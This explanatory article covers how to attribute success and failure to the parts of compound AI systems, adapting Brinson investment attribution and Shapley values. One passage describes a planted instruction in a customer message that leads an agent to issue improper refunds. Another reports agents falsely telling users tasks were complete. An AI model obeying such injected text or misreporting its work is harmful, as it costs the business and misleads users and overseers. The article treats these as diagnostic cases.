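# Attributing good and bad outcomes to the components of compound AI systems

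## Why can a system's overall score hide what its parts do?

A compound AI system produces its results through several interacting parts, at least one of them an AI model. A typical example is an online shop's customer-service agent. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged and asks for a refund. A router reads the message and picks the model or workflow to handle it. A planner, usually a language model, lists the steps: find the order, check the refund rules, pay, and confirm. A retriever searches the shop's documents for the relevant policy. An executor carries out the plan by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that look up an account or issue a refund, and a verifier checks the outcome before the system closes the request. A component is any part that developers can change or replace separately, which includes each of these parts as well as prompts.

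Developers usually judge a compound AI system by one number, the share of requests it gets right. Attribution means dividing an outcome, or the difference between two outcomes, among the components or steps that produced it.

*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term "compound AI system" to a 2024 Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues. The paper reserves the term for systems with a large language model at the core, while *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) applies it to a rail-inspection system that combines several vision networks. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that people use "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" for much the same thing. It represents the system as a graph, with an operation at each node and connections that switch on or off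 depending on the request. This matters for attribution because two requests to one system can pass through different parts. For example, most of the shop's customers never use the refund tool.

Such systems are common because a language model alone has known gaps. It generates false claims, lacks information about events after its training, and can process only a limited amount of text at once. Retrievers and tools fill some of those gaps, and routers save money by sending easy work to cheaper models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of deployed agents coordinate more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered that question. Even an agent with a single model is compound. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model plus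 the software that lets it plan, act and observe the result in a loop. Engineers often use the term "harness" for everything around the model that organises its work, including planning, memory, tool handling and completion checks. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

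### Two releases with the same score

Suppose the shop compares an old and a new release of its agent on 1,000 requests. Of these, 900 are routine, such as questions about delivery dates, and 100 are for refunds. The developers have changed two components, the planner and the refund tool.

| Requests | Old release solves | New release solves |
|---|---|---|
| 900 routine | 720 (80%) | 750 (83%) |
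| 100 refunds | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

The better planner adds 30 routine successes and the worse refund tool fails on 30 more refunds, so the overall score doesn't change. The tie also depends on the mix of requests. If refunds double to 200 in every 1,000, as they might in January, the old release still solves 800 requests and the new one solves about 767.

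The fault would have been hard to see even without the planner's help. Thirty lost refunds lower the overall score by only 3 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 requests, the difference between the scores has a standard error (the typical size of a random gap) of about 1.8 points, so a 3-point drop is below the usual threshold of two standard errors. Among refunds alone, the drop is 30 points, more than four times the standard error of about 6.4.

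Splitting the score by type of request takes little effort and is worth doing first, but it doesn't show which component is responsible. Refund requests also pass through the planner, and a planner that had started to skip the eligibility check could produce the same table. To find the cause, the developers have to ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened if one thing had been different. They can put the old refund tool back into the new release and run the 100 refunds again. If about 80 succeed, the tool made the difference, though possibly only in combination with the new planner. Running the new tool under the old planner would test that. If changing both components together has a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the effects of changing each one alone, the difference is called an interaction effect.

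Every comparison of this kind needs a baseline, the reference system against which the developers measure a component's effect. The agent has 30 fewer successes with the new refund tool than with the old one, but 50 more than with no refund tool, when it could pay nobody. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret either one.

Task-by-task counts show the same cancelling in real systems. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents' results on office tasks with and without libraries of "skills", which are written procedures the model can use while it works. Across eighteen comparisons, the skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. One library fixed 14 of 94 questions about financial documents but broke 13 others, so the pass rate rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. Some of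 those flips are luck, because Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition, and an agent that solves a task half the time can succeed on one run and fail on the next even if nothing changes.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce that problem by running every task eight times. They studied sixteen agents whose harnesses an automated process had rewritten while the model stayed fixed. Every rewritten agent solved some tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, but also failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the original had solved at least once. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten tasks in this way. Chance could still affect the results on the hardest tasks, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

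### What end-to-end and isolated tests miss

An end-to-end test feeds in a request and checks the final result. It is the right test of whether the system works, but it can't locate a cause because the result combines the effects of every component that handled the request. Developers can also test each component alone, on inputs they have prepared for it. Chowdhury and D'Souza argue that these isolated tests miss faults that arise only when components interact, and don't show how an error travels from one component to the next.

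*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) opens with a question-answering system that ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its accuracy had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59. A rebuild of the search index had changed how the system measured similarity between texts, so 40% of the documents the retriever returned were irrelevant. The model still wrote fluent answers from them, and every health check passed. Of the 150 incidents in the paper's sample, 51% involved this kind of silent decline, which teams took 4.2 days on average to notice, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The sample leans towards a few open-source frameworks and companies, and it can only include failures that somebody eventually noticed.

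That case is weaker evidence against isolated testing than it looks, because the health checks measured only speed, error rates and uptime. An isolated test that scored the relevance of the retriever's documents would probably have caught the fault on the first day.

*Experience Rot* (2026) gives a cleaner example, in which agents had learned from earlier tasks how to use a tool with incomplete documentation. Agents with valid experience succeeded in every task, and agents with no experience succeeded in 63%. When the researchers changed the tool, for instance by renaming the field for the people invited to an event from "attendees" to "guests", agents with the old experience succeeded in only 23%. The tool worked as its new definition specified, so it would pass a test on its own, and the agents' memory would pass a test against the earlier version of the tool. The failures came from using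 the old memory with the new tool. The service also accepted the outdated calls, and the agents told users that the job was done, in one case for an event stored with no participants. A wrong result that the system accepts as complete is a false pass, and a score that relies on the agent's own report counts it as a success.

The remaining option is to examine components while the whole system runs. *AgentEval* (2026) scores each step of a run separately. In a pilot, a team loosened the wording of a customer-service agent's prompt. The step scores showed that the agent then prepared worse inputs for its account lookup and that the problem spread to later steps. The team reverted the change within hours. In simulated updates, end-to-end testing needed four times as many test cases as step scoring for the same statistical power. However, of the 23 regressions that step scoring flagged in the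 pilot, only 8 were genuine, while 12 were borderline and 3 were false alarms. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which covers twelve months of production use, reports that speed and error figures for each model did not reveal problems in the system as a whole. The engineers learned more by changing one component at a time and comparing live results.

### Three different questions about responsibility

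"Which component is responsible?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

A developer may want to know what a component contributes on average. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured this for planning in simulated retail customer service. They gave agents either a prewritten plan for the task or a text of equal length made of shuffled words from the shop's policy, and matched the runs by model, task and repetition. Using the shuffled text as the baseline rules out the possibility that any extra text would have helped. Over 265 matched comparisons, the real plan raised success by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The effect was near zero for one model, Kimi, so the average is specific to the models and tasks tested. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution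 in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that an agent's contribution depends on the workflow around it. For the same reason, a component's added value can depend on what is already in place when developers add it. The attribution then depends on the order of changes even when the total doesn't, which is called path dependence. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging a component's added value over every order in which the components could be added.

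An average can't explain why an agent paid one customer a refund it should have refused. To find out, an investigator starts with the trace, a step-by-step record of a single run that includes whatever inputs, outputs and tool calls the developers logged. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example in which a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and refund everything. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but it only carried out the decision made in the step before, so rewriting the refund tool would not have fixed the problem. The trace shows all four steps but doesn't mark which one caused the refund. Shah therefore uses counterfactual reruns, which run the system again from a chosen point with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. Because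 a model's choices vary from run to run, one rerun proves little, so Shah compares the share of bad outcomes over many reruns. Investigators usually hope to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

A router that learns from feedback stores a weight for each option, which reflects how strongly it has learned to prefer that option. Armstrong (2026), in *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State*, multiplies these weights along the path to each component. If the router gives 60% of its weight to a group of models and 70% of that to one model in the group, that model holds 42%. This figure describes the router's preference exactly, but Armstrong notes that it doesn't measure the model's quality or what the system would lose without it. Preference can match quality. In a test with eighteen models on 880 programming problems,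 the strongest six ended up with about two thirds of the weight, although Armstrong had grouped the models by quality beforehand. But preference can also differ from quality. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) finds that trained routers have a standing preference for premium models, whatever the request. When the researchers kept only the part of each score that depended on the request, this preference fell to between 46.0% and 49.4%, close to no preference either way.

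A component can be judged differently depending on whether we look at its average contribution, its role in a single outcome, or the traffic it receives. An expensive model in the shop's agent might add almost nothing on average over a cheap one and have caused yesterday's wrong refund, yet still receive most of the traffic because the router set its weights in a month when the cheap model was worse.

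### Who needs the answers

Developers need to attribute outcomes to components to decide what to fix. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports that 63% of 27 surveyed AI product companies have low confidence that model updates improve their products. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) suggests this doubt is reasonable. It reports on a survey of companies with at least 100 employees. Among respondents whose company had replaced the model in a working application, 45% said either that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. Engineers tailor prompts, tools and tests to one model, so these can be a poor fit for a stronger model that replaces it. Many teams also lack the means to check whether a new model helps. In 75% of the twenty cases that Pan and colleagues studied, teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected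 answers.

Auditors have to decide whether a system is safe enough to run, and a matching total doesn't reassure them if the losses fall on refunds or medical questions. The problem is more pressing when no person reviews a change before it goes live. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents let some changes through on automated evaluation alone, or plan to within a year. A month earlier the figure was 75%. An automated gate that compared only the totals, 800 and 800, would have let the shop's new release through. Attribution also affects who has to act, since Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several organisations work together, no single organisation can reach every part.

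Investment firms faced a similar problem decades earlier. Suppose a pension fund returns 9% in a year when its benchmark, the market index used as a baseline, returns 8%. The extra percentage point may come from holding more in the industries that did well or from choosing better shares within each industry, and a gain from one can hide a loss from the other. Clients who paid for skill wanted to know which they were getting, and in the 1980s Brinson attribution gave the industry a standard way to divide the extra return between the two sources. The method is only an imperfect analogy for AI components, because a portfolio's return is the weighted sum of its holdings' returns, whereas a planner and a refund tool have no separate returns to add up.

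## How does investment performance attribution divide a result among decisions?

Performance attribution is older than the Brinson method. Bacon (2019), in *Performance Attribution*, traces it to 1972, when the economist Eugene Fama split a portfolio's return above the risk-free rate into two parts. The first part, the reward for bearing market risk, equals the portfolio's beta (how strongly it moves with the market) multiplied by the market's return above the risk-free rate. Fama called the remainder selectivity, the return from picking good securities at that level of risk. Suppose cash earns 2%, the market returns 8%, and a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 returns 10%. Of the portfolio's 8 percentage points above cash, 7.2 come from market risk and 0.8 from selectivity.

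In the same year, a working group of Britain's Society of Investment Analysts introduced notional funds, imaginary portfolios that differ from the real one in a known way. One notional fund held each part of the market in the proportion that a pension fund's trustees intended, and earned the index return on each. Another earned the same index returns but used the manager's actual proportions. The two funds differ only in their proportions, so the gap between their returns measures the effect of the manager's decision to change them.

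In *Investment performance of pension funds* (1977), the British actuary Holbrook drew on six years of work for trustees who wanted an independent assessment. Holbrook arranged notional funds in the order of the fund's decisions: the trustees' long-term policy, then short-term departures from it, then the choice of particular investments. Brinson and Fachler (1985) published formulas for the effect of each decision in each market. *Determinants of Portfolio Performance* (Brinson, Hood and Beebower, 1986) set out the four-part framework that made the method famous. Bacon traces the formulas in both papers to a 1974 discussion at the Faculty of Actuaries.

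### Switching on one decision at a time

Analysts use a notional portfolio to work out what the return would have been if the manager had made only one of the decisions. Brinson and colleagues considered two decisions: how much to put into each asset class, such as shares or bonds (the weights), and which securities to buy within it. For each decision, a portfolio can follow either the benchmark or the manager, which gives four portfolios that the 1986 paper numbers as quadrants. Quadrant I, the baseline, has the benchmark's weights and returns. Quadrant II has the manager's weights and the benchmark's returns. Quadrant III has the benchmark's weights and the manager's returns within each asset class. Quadrant IV is the real portfolio.

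The same device works for a router that divides tasks between two agents, although this transfer is an illustration and not an established practice. Let an agent's weight be its share of the tasks, and let its return be its success rate. In the baseline, Agent A and Agent B each get half of the tasks and succeed on 60% and 80% of them. In the actual system, Agent A gets 30% of the tasks and succeeds on 70%, while Agent B gets 70% and succeeds on 82%. The four quadrants then have these overall success rates:

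| | Baseline success rates | Actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual task shares (30/70) | II: 74.0% | IV: 78.4% |
| Baseline task shares (50/50) | I: 70.0% | III: 76.0% |

The system gained 8.4 points. The allocation effect, quadrant II minus quadrant I, is +4.0 points and comes from sending more work to the better agent. The selection effect, quadrant III minus quadrant I, is +6.0 points. In finance, selection means picking good securities within an asset class. For the router, it means the change in each agent's own success rate.

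Allocation and selection add up to 10.0 points, but the system gained only 8.4. The difference of −1.6 is the interaction effect. Agent A's success rate rose by 10 points and Agent B's by only 2, but the router had moved tasks away from Agent A, so the larger rise applied to fewer tasks. Analysts disagree about whether to report interaction separately or credit it to one of the decisions.

To get from totals to individual agents, let *i* stand for one agent (in finance, one asset class or sector). Wᵢ is its baseline weight and wᵢ its actual weight. Its baseline success rate is bᵢ and its actual success rate is rᵢ. The letter b without a subscript is the success rate of the whole baseline system, here 70%. The Brinson–Fachler formulas then give:

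| Effect | Formula for agent *i* | Agent A | Agent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (bᵢ − b) | +2.0 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Selection | Wᵢ × (rᵢ − bᵢ) | +5.0 | +1.0 | +6.0 |
| Interaction | (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (rᵢ − bᵢ) | −2.0 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| All effects | | +5.0 | +3.4 | +8.4 |

Agent A's allocation effect is positive because both factors are negative. The router gave Agent A 20 points less of the work, and Agent A's baseline success rate was 10 points below the average. The formulas cover only one period. Effects from several periods can't simply be added together, because returns compound.

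### How the baseline changes the answer

Practitioners associate a slightly different allocation formula, (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × bᵢ, with the 1986 paper. It leaves out the comparison with the overall baseline b. For the router, it gives Agent A −12 points and Agent B +16. The total is still +4.0 because the changes in weight sum to zero, so subtracting the same b from every agent's rate doesn't affect it. But a developer who saw Agent A's −12 might conclude that taking work away from it had been a mistake, when it helped. The −12 reflects the successes that left with Agent A's tasks, but not the fact that those tasks went to a better agent.

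A worked example in *Return Attribution* (Bacon and Wright, 2012) shows how the choice of formula can change which decision looks worst. The manager held too much in health care, which returned −2%, and too little in financial companies, which returned 12%, while the benchmark returned 8.2%. The 1986-style formula attributes a loss of 0.2 points to the health care decision and 1.2 to the financials decision, while Brinson–Fachler attributes 1.02 and 0.38. Bacon and Wright prefer the Brinson–Fachler figures, because a manager who invests in a weak sector also gives up what the rest of the market earned. Bacon doubts that Brinson and colleagues intended the 1986-style version, since their paper has no formula for individual sectors.

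The choice of baseline system matters even more. An even split is a weak baseline if the developers already know that Agent B is better. Suppose their baseline instead sends everything to Agent B, which succeeds on 80% of tasks. The router, at 78.4%, is then 1.6 points worse than the baseline. The allocation effect becomes −6.0 points, the selection effect +2.0 and the interaction effect +2.4. The router and the agents have not changed, but the effect attributed to routing has gone from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 6.0.

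Researchers who test routers face the same choice. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each router with a random choice of model, with the best single model, and with an oracle. The oracle uses the results to pick a model that solved each task, if any did. GPT-5 was the best of 13 leading models. Some routers improved on its average accuracy by up to 4%, but several did no better, and the commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% below it. OpenRouter chooses from its own pool of models, so some of that shortfall may come from the pool rather than the routing.

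An oracle is also a demanding baseline because it uses the correct answers to choose among models, so no real router could fully match it. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations. The best single model answered 65.7% correctly and the oracle 93.7%. The strongest router that saw only the question scored 2.6 points above the best model and 25.4 points below the oracle.

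Shihab and colleagues also warn against using the same test questions to pick the best model and to compare against it. The usual confidence interval treats this baseline as fixed in advance, even though it was selected using the same data. On a set of science questions, the usual interval for the oracle's advantage over the best model was 6.6 to 13.6 points, while an interval that accounted for the selection was 1.6 to 18.1 points. When they applied similar corrections to eleven policies, including three trained routers, they could not rule out that the best policy was no better than the best single model.

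People in finance also had a long argument about a baseline. Brinson and colleagues applied their framework to 91 large American company pension plans from 1974 to 1983. The plans' policies alone would have returned an average of 10.11% a year, but the plans returned 9.01%. Changing the weights lowered the average return by 0.66 percentage points, selection by 0.36 and interaction by 0.07. The paper became famous for finding that policy explained, on average, 93.6% of the variation in a plan's return over time. Many readers took this to mean that the managers' decisions hardly mattered.

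But most of that variation comes from the market rising and falling, which affects nearly every fund. Xiong, Ibbotson and colleagues (2010), in *The Equal Importance of Asset Allocation and Active Management*, studied 4,641 American equity funds over ten years and found that market movement accounted for 83% of the variation in returns. They then subtracted the funds' average return from each fund's return. Policy explained 48% of the remaining variation and active management explained 41%. Week-to-week changes in an AI system's success rate could similarly mislead developers if those changes mostly reflect how hard the requests were.

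Brinson and colleagues didn't have the plans' intended weights, so they used each plan's average weights over the ten years as the baseline. A plan that held too few shares for the whole decade would therefore show no loss from allocation, because the baseline included the same shortfall. Developers who used a router's own past average as the baseline would likewise miss the standing preference for premium models that *When LLM Routers Overpay* found, because the baseline would already include it.

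Researchers have applied investment attribution to AI agents, but only to the portfolios the agents choose. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) separates the returns of ten trading agents into market movement, broad tilts towards certain kinds of share, and the choice of individual shares. Every agent gained between 11% and 29% from the broad tilts. Nine lost money on individual choices, by as much as 77.8%. Among the four agents with the highest total returns, only Claude Opus 4.7 broke even on individual choices. Ranking the agents by total return therefore meant crediting them for holding what was already doing well. The analysis can't show which component inside an agent made the poor choices.

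### A router changes the tasks that each agent gets

The Brinson formulas treat an asset class's benchmark return as independent of what the investor does. This is nearly true for a small investor. A pension fund that buys a few more energy stocks doesn't noticeably change the return on the energy index. But when a router changes the share of tasks it sends to an agent, it usually also changes the mix of tasks that agent gets, so the agent's success rate can change even if the agent doesn't.

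The whole selection effect in the router example could have arisen this way. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are 500 questions about deliveries and 500 about products, and each agent's skill at each kind of question never changes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on delivery questions | 90% | 66% |
| Success on product questions | 30% | 94% |
| Baseline tasks | 250 delivery, 250 product | 250 delivery, 250 product |
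| Baseline success rate | 60% | 80% |
| Actual tasks | 200 delivery, 100 product | 300 delivery, 400 product |
| Actual success rate | 70% | 82% |

The weights and success rates are the same as before, so the formulas again give a selection effect of +6.0 points, even though neither agent improved. The router produced all 8.4 points, 4.0 by sending more work to Agent B and 4.4 by matching questions to the agent that handles them well. If the developers had also given Agent A a new prompt that month, they might have credited the prompt with an improvement that came from the router.

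Testing every agent on the same tasks fixes this. The developers run the old and new versions of both agents on all 1,000 questions. Both versions of Agent A solve 60%, and both versions of Agent B solve 80%. The developers can then build a sequence of notional systems using Holbrook's method. A random 50/50 split between the old agents solves 70% of the questions, a random 30/70 split solves 74%, and the real router with the old agents solves 78.4%. The last step replaces the old agents with the new ones, which adds nothing in this case.

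A simpler repair is to treat each combination of agent and question type as a separate segment. The formulas then correctly give +8.4 for allocation and zero for selection and interaction. This works only if the question types capture what the router responds to. If the router also sends the harder product questions to Agent B, the success rates within the segments will shift too. Li and colleagues found that leading routers did about as well as a simple rule that assigns each dataset to the model that scores best on it. This suggests that broad types may capture much of what current routers do, at least on benchmarks whose subjects are easy to tell apart.

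Testing models on the same tasks costs money. Li and colleagues used about 1,000 hours of processor time and paid $2,772 in fees to collect 391,645 results for their two groups of models. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, consider this approach impractical for many deployments, partly because new models keep arriving and the results go out of date. Records from normal use are much cheaper, but they contain only the result of the model that the router chose, so they don't show how Agent A would have done on a question that went to Agent B. Investors have less of this problem because they can look up a share's return whether or not they bought it.

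Tsiourvas and colleagues fill the gap with a doubly robust estimator. A statistical model predicts how well an agent would do on each task. If the agent handled the task, the estimator takes the difference between the actual result and the prediction, divides it by the probability that the router would choose that agent, and adds this correction to the prediction. For example, take ten similar tasks with a predicted success rate of 0.6, and a router that gives the agent each task with a probability of 0.2. The agent gets two of them, solves one and fails the other. The estimate for the solved task is 0.6 + (1 − 0.6)/0.2 = 2.6, and for the failed one it is 0.6 + (0 − 0.6)/0.2 = −2.4. The other eight stay at 0.6. The average is 0.5, so the correction has replaced a prediction that was too high with the rate the agent achieved. In practice, two results would be far too few, and small probabilities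 make the estimates very noisy.

With enough data, the estimator gives the right answer if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. It also requires that every agent have some chance of getting every kind of task, and that the records include everything that influenced both the router's choice and the result. A working router may not meet these requirements. For example, if the router always sends refund disputes to Agent B, the records contain no evidence about how Agent A would handle them. The shop could fix that by sending a small random share of suitable tasks to each agent, though some answers would be worse.

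Even with perfect data, the formulas need a weighted sum. A router provides one because each task goes to one agent, but a retriever and a language model work on the same task one after the other. If the retriever finds the right policy 90% of the time and the model then applies it correctly 80% of the time, the system succeeds on 90% × 80% = 72% of tasks (assuming that it always fails without the right policy). Developers can still create notional systems by replacing one component at a time with its baseline version, but they have to run those systems instead of calculating the results from weights.

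### Following the system's own order of decisions

Bacon and Wright argue that an attribution is of little use unless it reflects the decisions the manager actually made. One European portfolio they analyse returned 8.30%, 0.85 points more than its benchmark's 7.45%. When they group the shares by country, allocation contributes +1.20 points and selection −0.35. When they group the same shares by industry, allocation contributes −2.30 and selection +3.15. The manager looks good at allocation and poor at selection in the first analysis, and the reverse in the second, although both calculations are correct. If the manager first decided how much to put into each country and then picked shares there, only the grouping by country describes those decisions.

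Attribution also depends on who made each decision. In another of their examples, a fund's owner divides money between two managers, one of whom divides their share between large and small companies. The fund beat its benchmark by 0.98 points. Measured by market segment, allocation subtracted 0.07 points, mainly because that manager held too little in small companies. Measured by manager, allocation added 0.04 points, because the owner had given more money to the manager whose part of the market did better. For the same reason, a company that chooses which AI supplier to use and a supplier whose router chooses among its own models could need separate attributions.

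The order of the decisions also determines which weights belong in the formulas. Most routers choose an agent before any agent starts work, so an agent's improvement can help only on the tasks it receives. In that case, selection should use the actual weights, wᵢ × (rᵢ − bᵢ). Bacon recommends this formula for managers who divide the money first and pick shares afterwards. If same-task tests had shown that the agents in the original example improved, the router would get credit for 4.0 points and the agents for 4.4.

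Some systems instead run every agent on every task before a selector picks one of the answers. Shihab and colleagues put such selectors in a separate cost category, because the system has to generate all the answers before it can choose. Since the agents finish before the selector acts, it makes sense to measure their improvement at the baseline weights first, which gives 6.0 points, and then to measure the selector's choices among the improved answers, which gives 2.4. The total is 8.4 in either system. Running every agent also allows the same-task comparison without further runs, as long as the developers keep and score the answers that the selector rejected.

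Adding more decisions quickly makes the results hard to read. *Performance Attribution for Equity Portfolios* (Lu and Kane, 2023) counts the terms produced when an analyst groups shares in several ways at once. Three groupings, such as country, industry and company size, produce 7 allocation terms, 7 selection terms and 49 interaction terms. Four groupings produce 15, 15 and 225. This is a practical reason to include only the decisions the system makes. If the shop's router never uses the customer's country, a breakdown by country can still show which customers get worse service, but its allocation figure would not measure a choice about countries.

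## Who gets the credit for an effect that two parts produce together?

Suppose the online shop tests four versions of its agent on the same set of difficult requests. The simplest version has neither a planner nor a verifier, so the executor works straight from the customer's message and nothing checks the outcome. The success rates are:

| | No verifier | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| No planner | 40% | 45% |
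| Planner | 50% | 75% |

The full agent gains 35 points over the simplest one. When each part is added alone, the planner adds 10 points and the verifier adds 5, which accounts for only 15 of the 35. The developers could instead remove each part from the full agent. Without the planner, success falls by 30 points, and without the verifier, it falls by 25. Those losses total 55 points, more than the 35 that the two parts add together.

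The interaction effect, 75 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 20 points, explains both mismatches. Adding each part alone leaves it out, so the two gains sum to 15 points, 20 less than the combined gain of 35. Removing each part in turn counts it twice, so the two losses sum to 55 points, 20 more than the combined gain.

Such an effect could arise because a plan that lists the expected result of each step lets the verifier check each step against it, and a failed check prompts the planner to revise the plan. Without a plan, the verifier can only judge whether the final result looks reasonable, and mistakes in the plan reach the customer if there is no verifier to catch them.

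### The argument about interaction in finance

Investment analysts have argued for decades about the interaction term in the Brinson formulas, which multiplies the change in a sector's weight by the change in its return. A planner and a verifier have no portfolio weights, so the analysts' arguments apply only by analogy, but anyone evaluating the two must also choose whether to report the interaction separately or credit it to one part.

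Bacon reviews the main positions. Laker argued in 2000 that a properly calculated interaction term helps explain a portfolio's performance, sometimes more than the other effects do. The shop's agent supports this view, since the interaction adds 20 points, more than either part adds alone. A developer who saw only "+5" for the verifier might remove it to save money and lose 25 points. But the interaction term doesn't show how the parts work together, and in finance even its sign can mislead. A manager who holds too little of a sector and picks poor shares within it gets a positive interaction effect, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

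The usual argument against reporting interaction is that nobody decides it. Morningstar, the investment data company, says it doesn't represent an explicit decision by the manager. Campisi and Bacon conclude that analysts need not calculate it and can include it in selection. Bacon bases this on the order of decisions when the manager sets the weights before picking shares.

This argument works for the shop if its decisions had a similar order. Suppose the agent had used the planner for a year before an engineer built the verifier. The decision to build the verifier then added 25 points. But if both parts arrived in the same release, there is no order to justify crediting the verifier with 25 points and the planner with 10, rather than the verifier with 5 and the planner with 30. People also sometimes choose an interaction deliberately. The engineer may have chosen this verifier because it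 can read plans, just as a manager may put more money into the sectors where they pick shares well.

Spaulding takes a middle position. In Bacon's account, Spaulding recommends calculating the interaction, investigating it, and then either assigning it or, preferably, showing it separately with an explanation. Spaulding also acknowledges that the interaction term can mislead, for example when a manager invests in a sector that the benchmark leaves out. The benchmark weight is then zero, so the selection formula gives zero and the result of the manager's stock picks appears as interaction. The same would happen with a new Agent C that got no tasks from the baseline router. If Agent C improved by 10 points and the new router gave it 20% of the tasks, the formulas would give no selection effect and 2 points of interaction.

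The Spaulding Group, Spaulding's firm, would rather assign interaction after some analysis than by a fixed rule. When analysts do merge it with selection, the firm likes to see the label "Selection + Interaction", though it notes that reports rarely mention the merger. AI developers could do the same by writing "Verifier, including its joint effect with the planner: 25 points" instead of "Verifier: 25 points", so that readers don't expect 25 points from adding the verifier to an agent that has no planner.

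The argument resurfaced in November 2025, when Spaulding (2025) wrote to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, about its draft guide to reporting attribution. The draft described interaction as an "unintended cross-product" that certain models may create. Spaulding objected that this wording was biased against interaction, which results from two real decisions even if it isn't a decision itself. But Spaulding "heartily" agreed with the draft's advice that firms combine interaction with selection or show it separately.

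Spaulding also disputed the draft's treatment of geometric attribution, which compares returns by division instead of subtraction. The draft said that this method doesn't calculate a separate interaction. Spaulding replied that it can, depending on the weights the analyst uses, and Bacon's review likewise says that analysts can derive a geometric interaction effect. Switching to division doesn't remove the interaction in the shop's agent. The planner alone multiplies the success rate by 1.25, and the verifier alone multiplies it by 1.125. Without an interaction, multiplying by both factors would give the full agent a success rate of 56.25%, but it solves 75% of requests.

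Some interactions disappear when developers measure improvements as ratios instead of percentage-point differences. If a system's success rate is its retriever's success rate times its model's, improving both adds more percentage points than the sum of the gains from improving each alone. The ratios don't interact, because the ratio for the joint improvement equals the product of the two separate ratios. Developers who report an interaction therefore need to say which scale they used.

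Other analysts try to avoid the interaction term. Blintz argues in *Regression-based Performance Attribution* that the standard method must assume a hierarchy of decisions, so it can't handle simultaneous decisions and produces unwanted cross products. Blintz instead uses a regression to break each share's return into components. Hentschel (2024) removes the term with a constrained regression.

A simplified version of the idea, again only an illustration, shows what such a constraint can do. Suppose the planner's effect, *p*, and the verifier's effect, *v*, must add up to the full gain of 35 points. Choosing the values closest to what each part adds alone, by minimising (*p* − 10)² + (*v* − 5)², gives *p* = 20 and *v* = 15. The effects now add up without an interaction term, but each includes half of the 20-point interaction, so each overpredicts by 10 points what its part achieves alone.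 They imply that the agent would solve 60% of requests with only the planner, when it actually solves 50%, and 55% with only the verifier, when it actually solves 45%.

Giving up separate interaction terms may make sense for a large portfolio. Lu and Kane counted 225 of them for shares grouped in four ways, which is too many to interpret. With two components and four success rates, there is much less reason to give up the one interaction term.

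### Averaging over every order

The constrained regression gave the same answer as the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way for the members of a group to divide what they win together. The Shapley value credits each component with the change it makes when added, averaged over every order in which the components can be added. If the planner is added first, it gets 10 points and the verifier gets 25. If the verifier is added first, it gets 5 points and the planner gets 30. The planner's average is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and the verifier's is (25 + 5)/2 = 15.

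For a larger system, let *n* be the number of components. Let *S* be any group of components that leaves out component *i*, let |*S*| be the size of that group, and let *v*(*S*) be the success rate with only those components in place. The Shapley value of component *i* is a sum over all such groups:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the group's weight, which is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group comes before component *i*. The second is what component *i* adds to the group. With four components, there are eight groups. The empty group and the group of all three other components each have a weight of one quarter, and the other six each have a weight of one twelfth.

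Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The credits must add up to the total gain (efficiency). Two components that add the same amount to every group must get the same credit (symmetry), and a component that never adds anything must get none (the null-player axiom). Finally, when two scores are added together, each component's credit for the total must equal the sum of its credits for the two scores (additivity). Additivity lets the shop attribute its refund and delivery results separately and then combine them, weighted by the number of requests of each type.

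With two components, the rule gives each one what it adds alone plus half of the interaction. The planner adds 10 alone, the verifier adds 5 alone, and their interaction adds 20, so the planner gets 20 and the verifier gets 15. If a gain requires three components, each gets a third of it.

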